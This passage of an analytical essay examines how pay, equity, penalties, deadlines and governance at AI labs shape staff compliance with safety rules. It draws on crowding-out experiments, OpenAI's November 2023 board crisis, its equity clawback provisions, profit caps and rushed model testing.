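High pay may also make it harder to find motivated staff. Carpenter and Gong describe an earlier experiment by Fehrler and Kosfeld in which mission-motivated workers made significantly more effort only when employers could screen them by offering lower-paying contracts. Accepting lower pay to work for a cause is some evidence of believing in it, so a lab that offers among the highest salaries in its industry learns very little about an applicant's beliefs when she accepts.

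### How a penalty can weaken a motive

So far, the employee's motive has stayed the same when her pay changed. But some penalties and rewards seem to weaken the motive itself, which economists call crowding out. The standard example comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents were late to collect their children, a teacher had to stay behind with them.

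Gneezy and Rustichini counted late arrivals at ten day-care centres for four weeks. Six of the centres, chosen at random, then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (a little under $3) for collecting a child more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. At the centres with the fine, the average number of late arrivals roughly doubled, from 8.0 a week before the fine to 16.4 during the twelve weeks it was in force. After these centres dropped the fine, the number stayed high, averaging 18.7 a week over the last four weeks. At the other centres it fell slightly over the same periods, from 10.0 to 9.2 and then 8.3. Ten centres is a small sample, but lateness rose at all six that imposed the fine.

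There are at least two explanations. One is that the fine gave parents information. Their contract stated the closing time but not the penalty for missing it, so a cautious parent might have feared that the centre would eventually expel their child. The fine suggested that nothing worse would happen. Parents then tested how much lateness the centre would tolerate, which fits the gradual rise over three or four weeks. After the centre withdrew the fine, they still knew it was lenient.

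The other explanation is that the fine changed how parents saw lateness. Before the fine, a teacher who stayed behind was doing them a favour, and they felt they shouldn't take advantage of it. Afterwards, she seemed to be selling a service, and parents bought as much of it as they found convenient. This explains the rise in lateness more easily than it explains why lateness didn't fall once the fine was removed and the service was free again. To account for that, Gneezy and Rustichini had to add a further norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", and they concluded that they couldn't tell from their data which explanation was right.

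Only the second explanation, that parents had been on time out of consideration for the teacher, involves crowding out in the strict sense. In that case the fine destroyed a good motive, and a harsher threat could make parents punctual but wouldn't bring back their consideration. If parents had instead feared an unknown punishment, the fine just replaced a vague threat with a mild one, and a harsher threat might have worked.

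Another experiment by the same researchers gives some support to the second explanation. They paid everyone 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. They promised some groups an extra 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer and said nothing about further payment to the rest. The people offered 0.1 shekels did worse than every other group, including those offered nothing extra. The tiny reward seems to have made people see the test as a badly paid job rather than something they were obliged to do their best on.

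The model of shipping and care can easily include crowding out. Suppose that b = 1 and g = 0.5, and that the lab introduces a penalty for carelessness. Avoiding the penalty is worth 0.3 to the employee for each unit of care. If the penalty did not affect her motive, each unit would be worth 1.3 to her. If it halves the motive, the total is only 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

| Situation | Value of a unit of care to the employee | Care |
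|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Penalty, motive unchanged | 1.3 | 1.07 |
| Penalty, motive halved | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Penalty withdrawn, motive still halved | 0.5 | 0 |

A penalty reduces her care whenever it adds less motivation than it destroys. In this example, a penalty of 0.5 would leave her care unchanged, and a larger one would increase it. Gneezy and Rustichini likewise accepted that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. But if the lab later withdraws the penalty and her motive doesn't recover, as in the last row, the lab ends up worse off than if it had done nothing.

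The table assumes that the lab can tell when a tester is careless and punish her for it. In practice, it might only be able to punish missing paperwork. A tester could then avoid the penalty by filling in every form, without looking any harder for dangers. If the policy also halved her motive, she would end up in the last row even though the penalty was still in force.

Crowding out is common but far from universal. The economist Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed fifty experiments in 2012 and found many cases in which incentives weakened people's moral or social motives, and a smaller number in which they strengthened them. They suggested that an incentive may weaken these motives by showing people that whoever set it distrusts them, or by making a moral decision look like a commercial one. It may also offend people who want to decide for themselves, or change the values people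 acquire over time.

Carpenter and Gong found no crowding out among their matched students, who produced slightly more when they were paid for each letter. The payment rewarded the students for something they already wanted to do, and nothing about it implied distrust, which makes the result less surprising.

A penalty is more likely to strengthen a motive if the people subject to it think it expresses a norm they share. When a French city fined parents who collected their children late from its day-care centres, lateness did not rise, unlike in Haifa. The city had involved parents in a working group and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused the staff, not by the cost of lateness. The fine also increased with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude children as a last resort. Several things differed from Haifa, so it isn't clear which of them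 mattered.

Penalties can also reassure people who are willing to follow a rule only if others do. A tester may feel foolish spending an extra week on a biology test if a colleague gets promoted after faking one. If the lab dismisses the colleague, it protects her motive to test properly and deters others from cheating. By contrast, if the lab deducts a small amount from her bonus for each late form, she may conclude that it regards carelessness as a minor expense.

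The parents in Haifa were customers risking a few shekels for a little convenience, so we shouldn't expect the same numbers from a lab's employees. But the risk of setting a penalty too low may be greater for highly paid researchers, since a fine that would worry a day-care assistant might be trivial to them. The explanation based on information also fits a lab fairly well. Staff often won't know what would happen to someone who ran a weak test, and they would learn from a published scale of minor penalties that the consequences were small.

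### Monitoring compared with legitimacy

In *Can Businesses Effectively Regulate Employee Conduct?* (2005), the psychologists Tom Tyler and Steven Blader used two studies of employees to compare how well two strategies get staff to follow rules. Under command and control, staff follow rules because the company monitors them and rewards or punishes what it sees. Under self-regulation, staff follow rules because they want to. Tyler and Blader expected that willingness to depend on whether employees think the company's values match their own, and whether they see the people who make the rules as legitimate, meaning entitled to make them.

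The outcomes included breaking rules, complying with them, and deferring to them willingly. In both studies, employees' own judgements influenced rule-following more than command and control did. Tyler didn't conclude that monitoring was useless, and the comparison can't show that an employer could safely abandon it. Staff may approve of a rule partly because they know that colleagues can't break it without being punished.

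Tyler and Blader's comparison also does not establish that employees follow rules because they consider their employer legitimate. The employees had different opinions of their employers, but they were not assigned at random to companies they considered legitimate. People who respect rules in general may both follow them and think well of those who make them. Someone who has broken a rule may also decide afterwards that it was illegitimate, because this makes his behaviour easier to justify.

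Despite these limits, the result probably matters more for AI researchers than for many other employees, since few supervisors could tell that a biology test's questions were slightly too hard. More monitoring might make matters worse if staff responded, as the multitask model predicts, by concentrating on the parts of a test that a supervisor can check.

In related work, Tyler found that employees' ethical judgements about their company depend mainly on procedural justice, meaning whether they think it makes decisions fairly. A lab could win some support for an unpopular safety rule by letting staff criticise the draft and explaining the final decision. But researchers may also judge a rule by its technical merits. If they think a test measures nothing useful, a fair procedure may persuade them to run it but not to run it well. Some will think a rule too weak but be less likely to object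 because they see management as legitimate.

### Stated values and perceived integrity

A lab that wants staff to agree with its rules can easily announce its values. In *The value of corporate culture* (2015), the economists Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales studied the values that large American companies in the S&P 500 index advertise on their websites. According to their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2014), 85% of these companies had a section on corporate culture. Innovation was the most popular value, at 80%, followed by integrity and respect at 70%. The researchers found no significant correlation between how often or how prominently a company advertised these values and how well it performed. They thought this was probably because claiming a value is easy, so everybody does it.

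Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales then used surveys of staff at more than 1,000 American companies, conducted by the Great Place to Work Institute, a firm that ranks employers. This time they did find a relationship, with companies performing better when employees considered top managers trustworthy and ethical. In an earlier draft, they also reported that the values a company advertised were uncorrelated with those its employees held, and even with those its managers held.

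Klein (2013), in *Guiso, Sapienza, and Zingales on Corporate Culture*, pointed out that the study's data came from a single period, so they can't show whether integrity causes success or success makes employees think better of their managers. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales tried to correct for this halo effect. Even if the correction worked, they measured performance by things like profits and share values. A lab's managers could be honest with staff about a plan to launch a model quickly, and the lab could make a lot of money from it, without the model being any safer.

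The finding about advertised values applies to labs more easily than the one about integrity. OpenAI and Anthropic both state their missions prominently, but on this evidence outsiders should infer very little from those statements about what staff value. Employees can judge better because they see whether management delays a launch when a test goes badly. A delay gives them some reason to believe in the safety framework, and restating the company's mission is unlikely to convince them without one.

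Guiso and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies were worse than others at sustaining integrity, while traditional measures of corporate governance made little difference. One possible reason is that shareholders who can sell at any time put more pressure on managers to raise the share price. At an AI lab, some of that pressure may come from the staff, because many of them own shares in the company even though they are supposed to be willing to delay its launches.

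## Does equity give staff a reason to resist the rules?

An employee who owns part of an AI lab becomes poorer, at least on paper, when a safety rule lowers the company's value. How much this matters to her depends on how many shares she holds and when she can sell them.

### How employee shares work

A startup usually promises a new employee a fixed number of shares that vest, or become hers, gradually. Under a common schedule, she gets a quarter of the shares after one year and the rest in monthly instalments over the next three years. If a lab promises a tester 4,800 shares on these terms and she leaves after 18 months, she keeps 1,800 and loses the other 3,000. While she works there, all her shares give her a reason to want the company to succeed, and the unvested ones also give her a reason to stay and to keep on good terms with the managers who could dismiss her.

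While the company is private, staff can't sell their shares on a stock exchange. They have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company invites them to sell some of their shares to investors at a set price. The company decides when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell. If it cancels an offer, staff may not know when the next one will come or at what price.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains why startups pay staff in equity. People with scarce skills can demand high pay, but a startup rarely has enough cash to meet those demands, and banks don't like lending to a business that may fail. So the startup offers its staff a share of the profits it hopes to make later.

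Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) gives OpenAI's March 2026 valuation as $852 billion. If an employee held $2 million in shares at that valuation, a launch delay that cut it by 5% would cost her $100,000 on paper. Such a holding probably has little effect on how most engineers work from day to day, because one person's extra effort can't noticeably raise the price of such a large company. But a tester with the same holding, whose findings could delay the launch, might lose the whole $100,000 by doing her job well. Shares can also matter a great deal when employees act together, because as a group they can affect the price.

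### Amoral drift

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) asked why a company listed on a stock exchange might pursue profit even if most of its owners would prefer it to behave better. In their main numerical example, a company can make $100 without polluting, or $150 by polluting and causing $60 of damage to other people. Pollution makes society worse off, since $150 − $60 is only $90.

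A shareholder in this model gives the damage a weight λ, between 0 (she ignores it) and 1 (she cares about it as much as about money). If she feels responsible for the decision, she votes for the clean option when

100 > 150 − 60λ

which means that λ has to be greater than 5/6. Suppose every shareholder has a λ of 0.9. In a vote, the clean option would win unanimously.

Now a bidder who cares only about money offers to buy the company for $120. He announces that if he gets more than half the shares, he will force the remaining owners to sell at a price that values the whole company at $110 and then start polluting. A shareholder with 1% of the company receives 1% of the amounts below.

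| Her decision | If the bid fails | If the bid succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sell to the bidder | $120 | $120 |
| Refuse | $100 | $110 |

Selling pays her more in both cases. Her few shares are also very unlikely to decide the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for the pollution. Everyone reasons the same way, so the bidder gets the company and makes $30, although all the sellers would have voted against his plan. A board that wants to keep its job can foresee this and starts polluting before anyone makes a bid. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift. The market doesn't correct it, because a buyer with a conscience would have to pay $150 for a polluting company that would be worth $100 after the cleanup.

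Hart and Zingales admitted the drift may be less serious than it once was. American law has made this kind of two-price bid very difficult, and companies' takeover defences now effectively force a bidder to hold a vote. But they thought some drift would persist as long as directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise the share price. Their preferred remedy was to let shareholders vote on company policy.

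They also mentioned in a footnote that a founder who *wants* a company to pursue profit can tie its managers' pay closely to profit. A lab that pays its staff in shares gives them a similar incentive, whatever its founders want.

### People the lab can't do without

OpenAI and Anthropic took precautions against profit-seeking shareholders by limiting what shareholders could do to their boards. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in 2025, argues that they guarded against the wrong people. Its argument has roughly these premises:

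1. The labs depend on a small supply of skilled researchers, and on computing power from a few large technology companies.
2. They couldn't pay for these entirely in cash, so they gave researchers and suppliers a stake in future profits.
3. People with a stake in future profits prefer riskier and more profitable strategies than people on fixed pay.
4. Researchers and suppliers can cripple the company by leaving, which ordinary shareholders can't do.
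5. Nothing in the labs' governance rules restrains researchers and suppliers as it restrains shareholders.

The chapter calls these people superstakeholders and concludes that they will push the labs towards profit even if shareholders have no power at all.

The third premise follows from the difference between salary and shares. Suppose a lab can choose between a cautious plan that makes it worth $100 billion for certain and a bold one that makes it worth either $300 billion or nothing, with equal chances. An employee on a salary prefers the cautious plan, because under the bold one she has an even chance of losing her job. An employee with shares stands to gain from the bold plan, which makes them worth 50% more on average. In most industries, fear of unemployment would still deter her, but according to the chapter, a skilled AI developer could soon find another job.

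However, this shows only that she has an incentive. She may have other motives, and a person who owns shares can still think the bold plan is reckless. The chapter acknowledges that outsiders may never fully understand its main example, the events at OpenAI in November 2023, and it introduces its own account with "one can imagine". It also says it "can only speculate" that OpenAI's directors misjudged the power of employees and Microsoft because they were too far from the daily business.

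### The November 2023 crisis

OpenAI's nonprofit board once had complete control of the company that employed the staff. The directors chose their own successors, and investors couldn't remove them. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), the directors apparently held little or no equity and had no duty to make a profit. OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

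OpenAI's board had six directors. Greg Brockman was the chair, Sam Altman was the chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever was the chief scientist. The other three did not work for OpenAI. Helen Toner was an AI researcher at Georgetown University, Adam D'Angelo was a former Facebook executive, and Tasha McCauley was a management scientist at the RAND Corporation.

On 17 November, directors told Altman in a video call that they were dismissing him as chief executive and removing him from the board. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no details. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the operating company and had committed up to $13 billion, learned of the dismissal moments before it happened.

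Microsoft and other investors, led by Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return, as did OpenAI's senior managers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". This may well have been a correct reading of the governance rules, since the directors owed their duty to the mission, but it can hardly have reassured anyone whose job and savings depended on the company.

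On 19 November, the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman, along with colleagues, would lead a new AI research team there. It also assured all OpenAI employees of jobs, and its chief technology officer said publicly that Microsoft would match their current pay.

The next day, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal and now said he regretted it. On 22 November the board gave in, and Altman became chief executive again. D'Angelo was the only director who stayed on. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

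The crisis had also threatened to cost staff a lot of money. When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI was preparing a tender offer in which Thrive would buy employees' shares at a valuation that the press put at about $86 billion. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that outside investors began pulling out of purchases from employees and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. After Altman's return, the sale to Thrive went ahead. It closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, compared with $29 billion a year earlier. (The chapter describes this as a rise of nearly 300%, but the value had nearly tripled, which is a rise of about 176%.)

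### Why did the staff sign?

Money is an obvious explanation for why employees signed the letter, since some had been about to become rich and the board's decision put that at risk. But leaving for Microsoft wouldn't have preserved the value of their OpenAI shares. An employee who signed for the money must have expected the board to give in, or thought the shares were already close to worthless and that she had little to lose by threatening to leave.

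The staff also had good reason to distrust the decision. The directors had dismissed a popular chief executive without explaining why, and the staff complained in their letter that the directors had produced no written evidence for their allegations. This fits Tyler's finding that employees judge a company largely by whether it makes decisions fairly. Such distrust doesn't explain why Sutskever signed the letter, because he was a director and presumably knew the reasons for the dismissal.

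If staff had only wanted a fair process, they could have asked for just an independent inquiry and a new board. They also demanded Altman's return, which could have come from personal loyalty, financial interest or both, since his return was probably the quickest way to save the share sale.

Others may have believed that OpenAI could do nothing for humanity if it fell apart. The threat to join Microsoft doesn't fit this belief well, since the new team there would have had no nonprofit board above it. The threat makes more sense if the signatories never expected to go. Some people presumably signed because almost everyone around them had. Once several hundred people had signed, one more name made little difference to the board, but an employee who refused might have had to explain herself to her colleagues. Hart and Zingales's shareholders sell for a similar reason, since no single sale decides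 the outcome.

These explanations all predict the same signatures, so we can't tell which is right from the number of people who signed. Companies often let staff sell only shares they have held for a minimum period, so OpenAI's share records could be used to compare employees who had just passed that limit with employees who had just missed it. The two groups should have had similar loyalties and beliefs, but the first had far more to lose from a cancelled sale. If the first group signed sooner or in greater numbers, that would be evidence that money influenced them. Comparing employees by the size of their holdings would be less reliable, because those with larger holdings had often worked there longer and might have been more loyal to Altman anyway.

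Private messages from those days would help identify the other motives. People who distrusted the process would have asked what Altman had done, and some might have waited to sign until they knew. People who signed for the sake of the mission should have been more likely than their colleagues to object when OpenAI later proposed weakening the nonprofit's control. Loyalty is harder to test, but one sign of it would be willingness to follow Altman to an employer that paid less.

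Money would also have changed the result only if it had influenced many people. If a fifth of the signatories had not signed because they had no shares at stake, 560 employees, or 73% of the staff, would still have signed, and the board would probably still have given in. The crisis is therefore strong evidence for the superstakeholder argument's claim that OpenAI's staff could defeat its board, but only weak evidence that their shares led them to do it. Fried and Reiter make a similar point about the directors, who may have dismissed Altman for reasons that had little to do with safety. They add that people's motives are often hidden, "sometimes even from themselves".

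### Shares as a reason to keep quiet

The superstakeholder argument is about employees who want the lab to move faster than its rules allow. Fear of losing shares can also silence employees who think it is moving too fast. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose equity that had already vested.

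Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in any document and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. Piper then published company documents from 2023 that bore his signature and allowed vested equity to be taken back. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from their promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual.

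OpenAI said it had never used the power, but the power may still have done harm. People who signed because of the threat would have said nothing in public, so OpenAI would have had no reason to carry it out. Employees normally become freer to speak as their shares vest, because they would lose less if they were dismissed. At OpenAI, the provision put vested shares at risk too, so an employee could have had more to lose the longer she stayed. Kokotajlo's refusal shows that other motives can outweigh a very large financial incentive, but a lab that relies on its staff to report problems can't assume that many of them would do the same.

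### Would a cap on profits help?

OpenAI formerly capped returns for employees as well as investors, and the caps were reportedly lower for later investors than for the first. OpenAI said the caps would encourage both groups to balance commerce with safety instead of maximising profit.

The legal scholar Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that caps have this effect, because they limit only what people earn from their stake and some owners hope to gain in other ways. A large technology company may invest in a lab to get early access to its models or to sell it computing power. In a survey of 79 corporate investment arms, only 11% put financial returns ahead of such strategic goals. This objection applies much more to Microsoft than to a researcher, who doesn't sell computing power. But a researcher may also gain from a fast launch in ways that caps don't affect, such as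 a better reputation or a better job elsewhere.

His other objection is that a cap can give its holder a reason to oppose a safety measure. In Weiss's example, two people each own half of a startup that they expect to sell for $100 million. Its managers propose a safety feature that is equally likely to raise the price to $120 million or lower it to $90 million. On average the price rises by $5 million, so an owner without a cap expects to gain $2.5 million. The other owner's stake is capped, so his expected gain or loss depends on the level of the cap.

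| Cap on his payout | Without the feature | With the feature, on average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | 0 |
| $50 million | $50 million | $47.5 million | −$2.5 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $52.5 million | +$2.5 million |

With the $50 million cap, he gets $45 million if the price falls but no more than $50 million if it rises. He can only lose money from the feature, so he will oppose it unless he cares enough about its benefit to society. The $500 million cap is too high to affect him.

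The example assumes that the safety measure is a gamble that pays off on average. Rules that simply cost the lab money cause more trouble, and caps work better in those cases. Suppose that a delay would certainly lower the startup's price from $200 million to $150 million. An owner without a cap loses $25 million, while an owner with a $50 million cap loses nothing and so has no financial reason to object. Weiss accepts that caps bring owners' interests closer to society's where the two conflict. Whether they do so in practice depends on how the company's value compares with each person's cap, and that comparison changes as the company grows, so two colleagues who joined in different years could have opposite interests in the same launch.

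Caps also make it harder to attract people. Weiss notes that startups rely on the chance of very large gains when they compete with big technology companies for talent. Investors disliked the caps too, and a $6.6 billion funding round in 2024 reportedly depended on OpenAI removing them within two years. After the restructuring of October 2025, OpenAI announced that all holders now owned ordinary stock that grows in value with the company. The pressure from investors suggests that they thought they might reach the caps, unlike a $500 million cap on a $50 million stake.

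### Directors who do too much

A lab could leave its employees' incentives alone and rely on directors who have no stake in its profits. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* raises the usual worry that such directors will do too little because they can't withstand pressure from investors, founders and staff. Fried and Reiter, who call these directors "mission guardians", think they may also do too much, and argue that guardians who answer to nobody can harm both investors and the mission.

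Their other example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, the board announced over Unilever's objections that it would not renew the licence of the company selling its ice cream in Israel. A long legal and political fight followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli company the right to sell the ice cream there permanently, which was the opposite of what the board wanted.

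Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, and Altman returned while most of the directors left. Sutskever, Murati and other researchers known for caution later left, and Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may have become less safe as a result.

Two cases are limited evidence, and it is hard to know how safe OpenAI would have been if the board had done nothing. Some of the cautious researchers might have left anyway. The directors' independence also may not have caused the failure at OpenAI. They had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the staff could make the dismissal pointless by leaving. A board with the same powers might have succeeded if it had explained its decision, or if most employees had agreed with it.

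Anthropic addresses this risk with what Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch", which lets a super-majority of its stockholders remove the guardians. This makes a confrontation like OpenAI's less likely, but it also makes the guardians more likely to be too timid. The full terms are not public, but if employees' shares count towards the super-majority, staff who opposed a safety decision could help vote out the guardians who defended it, without having to threaten to resign.

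### Buybacks, listings and pledges

Labs are no longer as short of cash as the superstakeholder argument assumes. According to *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an August report on a Russian technology site, OpenAI bought almost $7 billion of shares from current and former employees without outside investors, at a price based on its March valuation of $852 billion. A company that can spend this much could presumably pay its staff more in cash and less in equity, although OpenAI's cash comes largely from investors who want it to grow.

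Selling shares reduces an employee's stake in the next launch. It also gives her savings, which make it easier to leave or to argue with her manager. But those who kept their shares have done better so far. On 6 November 2026, OpenAI completed the first part of a funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, roughly 47% above the buyback price. Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars pour une valorisation de 1 250 milliards* (2026) warns that the comparison is approximate, because the two valuations may not have been calculated the same way. An employee who has watched colleagues miss such a gain may be less willing to sell next time.

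OpenAI had hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and has postponed its plans to list on a stock exchange. Anthropic was planning to list on the Nasdaq in mid-November. Journal du Net gives an expected value of about $1.5 trillion, down from an earlier $2 trillion. Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says that potential buyers were discussing a valuation of $1.2–1.3 trillion for OpenAI.

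A listing would eventually let employees sell their shares whenever they liked, without waiting for the company to arrange a tender offer. But first there is normally a lock-up, a period after the listing (often about six months) when insiders and staff may not sell. During the lock-up, employees can see their shares' value every day but cannot protect themselves from a fall. If a test found a serious danger in that period, delaying the launch could be unusually expensive for the people who had to report the danger.

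A listing would also bring back the problem Hart and Zingales originally described. A listed lab has thousands of small shareholders who feel little responsibility for what it does, and its directors may think they owe those shareholders the highest possible price. The staff would be as hard to replace as before.

Some employees have promised to give away much of their equity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. He added that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company had promised to match their donations. These pledges are some evidence that the people who made them aren't working mainly to get rich. But they don't remove the incentive to raise the share price, because a donor whose shares double in value can give away twice as much. An employee who plans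 to spend the money on malaria treatment could sincerely believe that a delayed launch would cost lives. Her reasons for wanting the launch would then be unselfish, and a cap on her personal wealth wouldn't change her mind.

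## How can committed staff still weaken or break the rules?

An employee who has pledged all her shares to charity and fears a catastrophe can still run a poor safety test. She may have too little time, or assume that someone else is covering what she leaves out. She may also think a rule is mistaken, or that the world will be safer if her employer stays ahead of its competitors. Hiring people who care about safety would not remove these causes, some of which affect committed people most.

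### Launch dates

In May 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, when the company's safety framework was five months old. In July, the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the required safety tests into a single week to meet the launch date, and that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests said that a week had been enough to finish them, but that this wasn't the best way to work.

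These accounts are compatible. In August, OpenAI published its ratings, which put the model at low for three kinds of danger and medium for the fourth, persuasion. The framework allowed release at medium, so as far as outsiders can tell, staff obeyed the rule. But a rushed test is more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to find one that isn't there.

A fixed launch date can reduce care, as bonuses do in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model. A tester who cared more about catastrophes would have had the same week for testing, and could have got more time only by asking colleagues to postpone a launch they were already preparing to celebrate.

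*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes "permanent rush cultures", in which managers make up for delays by cutting into safety margins. One of its examples is the submarine USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 after the US Navy had cut safety work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. Nobody has established why it sank, so the example is better evidence that deadlines displace safety work than that the cuts caused the sinking.

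Staff can also be too rushed to change the process that rushes them. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an Atlantic essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, he wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), a spokesperson replied that OpenAI pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it is improving its monitoring and expanding its work with outside evaluators. Both accounts could be true, since a company can delay a particular model and still leave its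 staff no time between launches to reconsider how they work.

### How an exception becomes normal

The best-known account of this process is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people, after a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. Vaughan found that NASA's managers had mostly followed safety rules, though she had expected to find that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the seals without causing an accident. Engineers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable, and started from that judgement when assessing the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On the eve of the launch, engineers at NASA's contractor warned against flying in the cold, but by then NASA had officially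 documented damaged seals as an acceptable risk for years.

The time OpenAI allowed for safety tests may have shrunk in a similar way. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days for some newer models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. If automation made up for the lost months, this wasn't a case of deviance becoming normal. But outsiders can't easily check this, and each launch without a disaster makes the shorter period look sufficient.

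Robinson objected more broadly to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, looks for problems and strengthens its safeguards in response. He argued that this guarantees periodic failures, and that they are growing as models become more capable. He wanted labs to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, and said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe. However, Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* notes that those industries learned much of what they know from disasters. Learning from failures is reasonable while they are small, so Robinson's argument depends on how bad the next one could be.

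Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, left OpenAI in February 2026 because the company had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT, a step Altman had described in 2024 as a last resort. OpenAI had promised to label ads clearly, keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers and not sell users' conversations to advertisers. In a New York Times essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.*, Hitzig wrote that advertising wasn't wrong in itself and that the first ads would probably follow these principles. She feared that later ones would not, because the income would give the company a strong incentive to override its own rules. She expected exceptions to become normal but did not claim that OpenAI had already broken its promises.

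Staff who are trying to make a lab safer can also develop informal practices that drift from written policy. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for policy violations involving sensitive information, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni reply that they acted within the working norms of the time. Korbak had been dealing with outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in while, they say, OpenAI was still developing its policies for such work. This is only their side. If they are right, colleagues had accepted a way of working that the written rules didn't clearly allow, and the three found out where the limit was when they were dismissed.

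### Promises that nobody owns

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Leike resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman responded publicly that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". A few days after the resignation, Kahn reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received close to 20% and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

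The wording of the promise made it hard to say when OpenAI was breaking it. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing power a year by July 2023. The team might have expected 20 units every year, or 20 units spread over four years, which is 5 a year. Because the promise covered only what OpenAI had secured by that date, the team's share of the total would also shrink as the company bought more. If OpenAI had 400 units a year by 2025, 5 units would be just over 1% of the total.

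How managers made these decisions isn't public, but a lab could break such a promise without anyone deciding to. Its leaders announce the commitment, but other people decide each week which team gets which chips. A manager turns down the safety team because a product will fail without the chips, and plans to make up for it next month, but then another product needs them. Each refusal might seem reasonable on its own. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands.

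When something goes wrong, the blame may fall on the last person in the chain. Kroll and colleagues give the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the car's software had also failed to recognise the victim. At a lab, the equivalent might be the tester who signed the final report. Punishing her would do little to change the decisions that left her with too little time or too few chips.

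### Doubts about the danger

Some people weaken a rule because they don't believe in the danger it addresses. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, Altman told the New Yorker that so many safety researchers had left because his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work.

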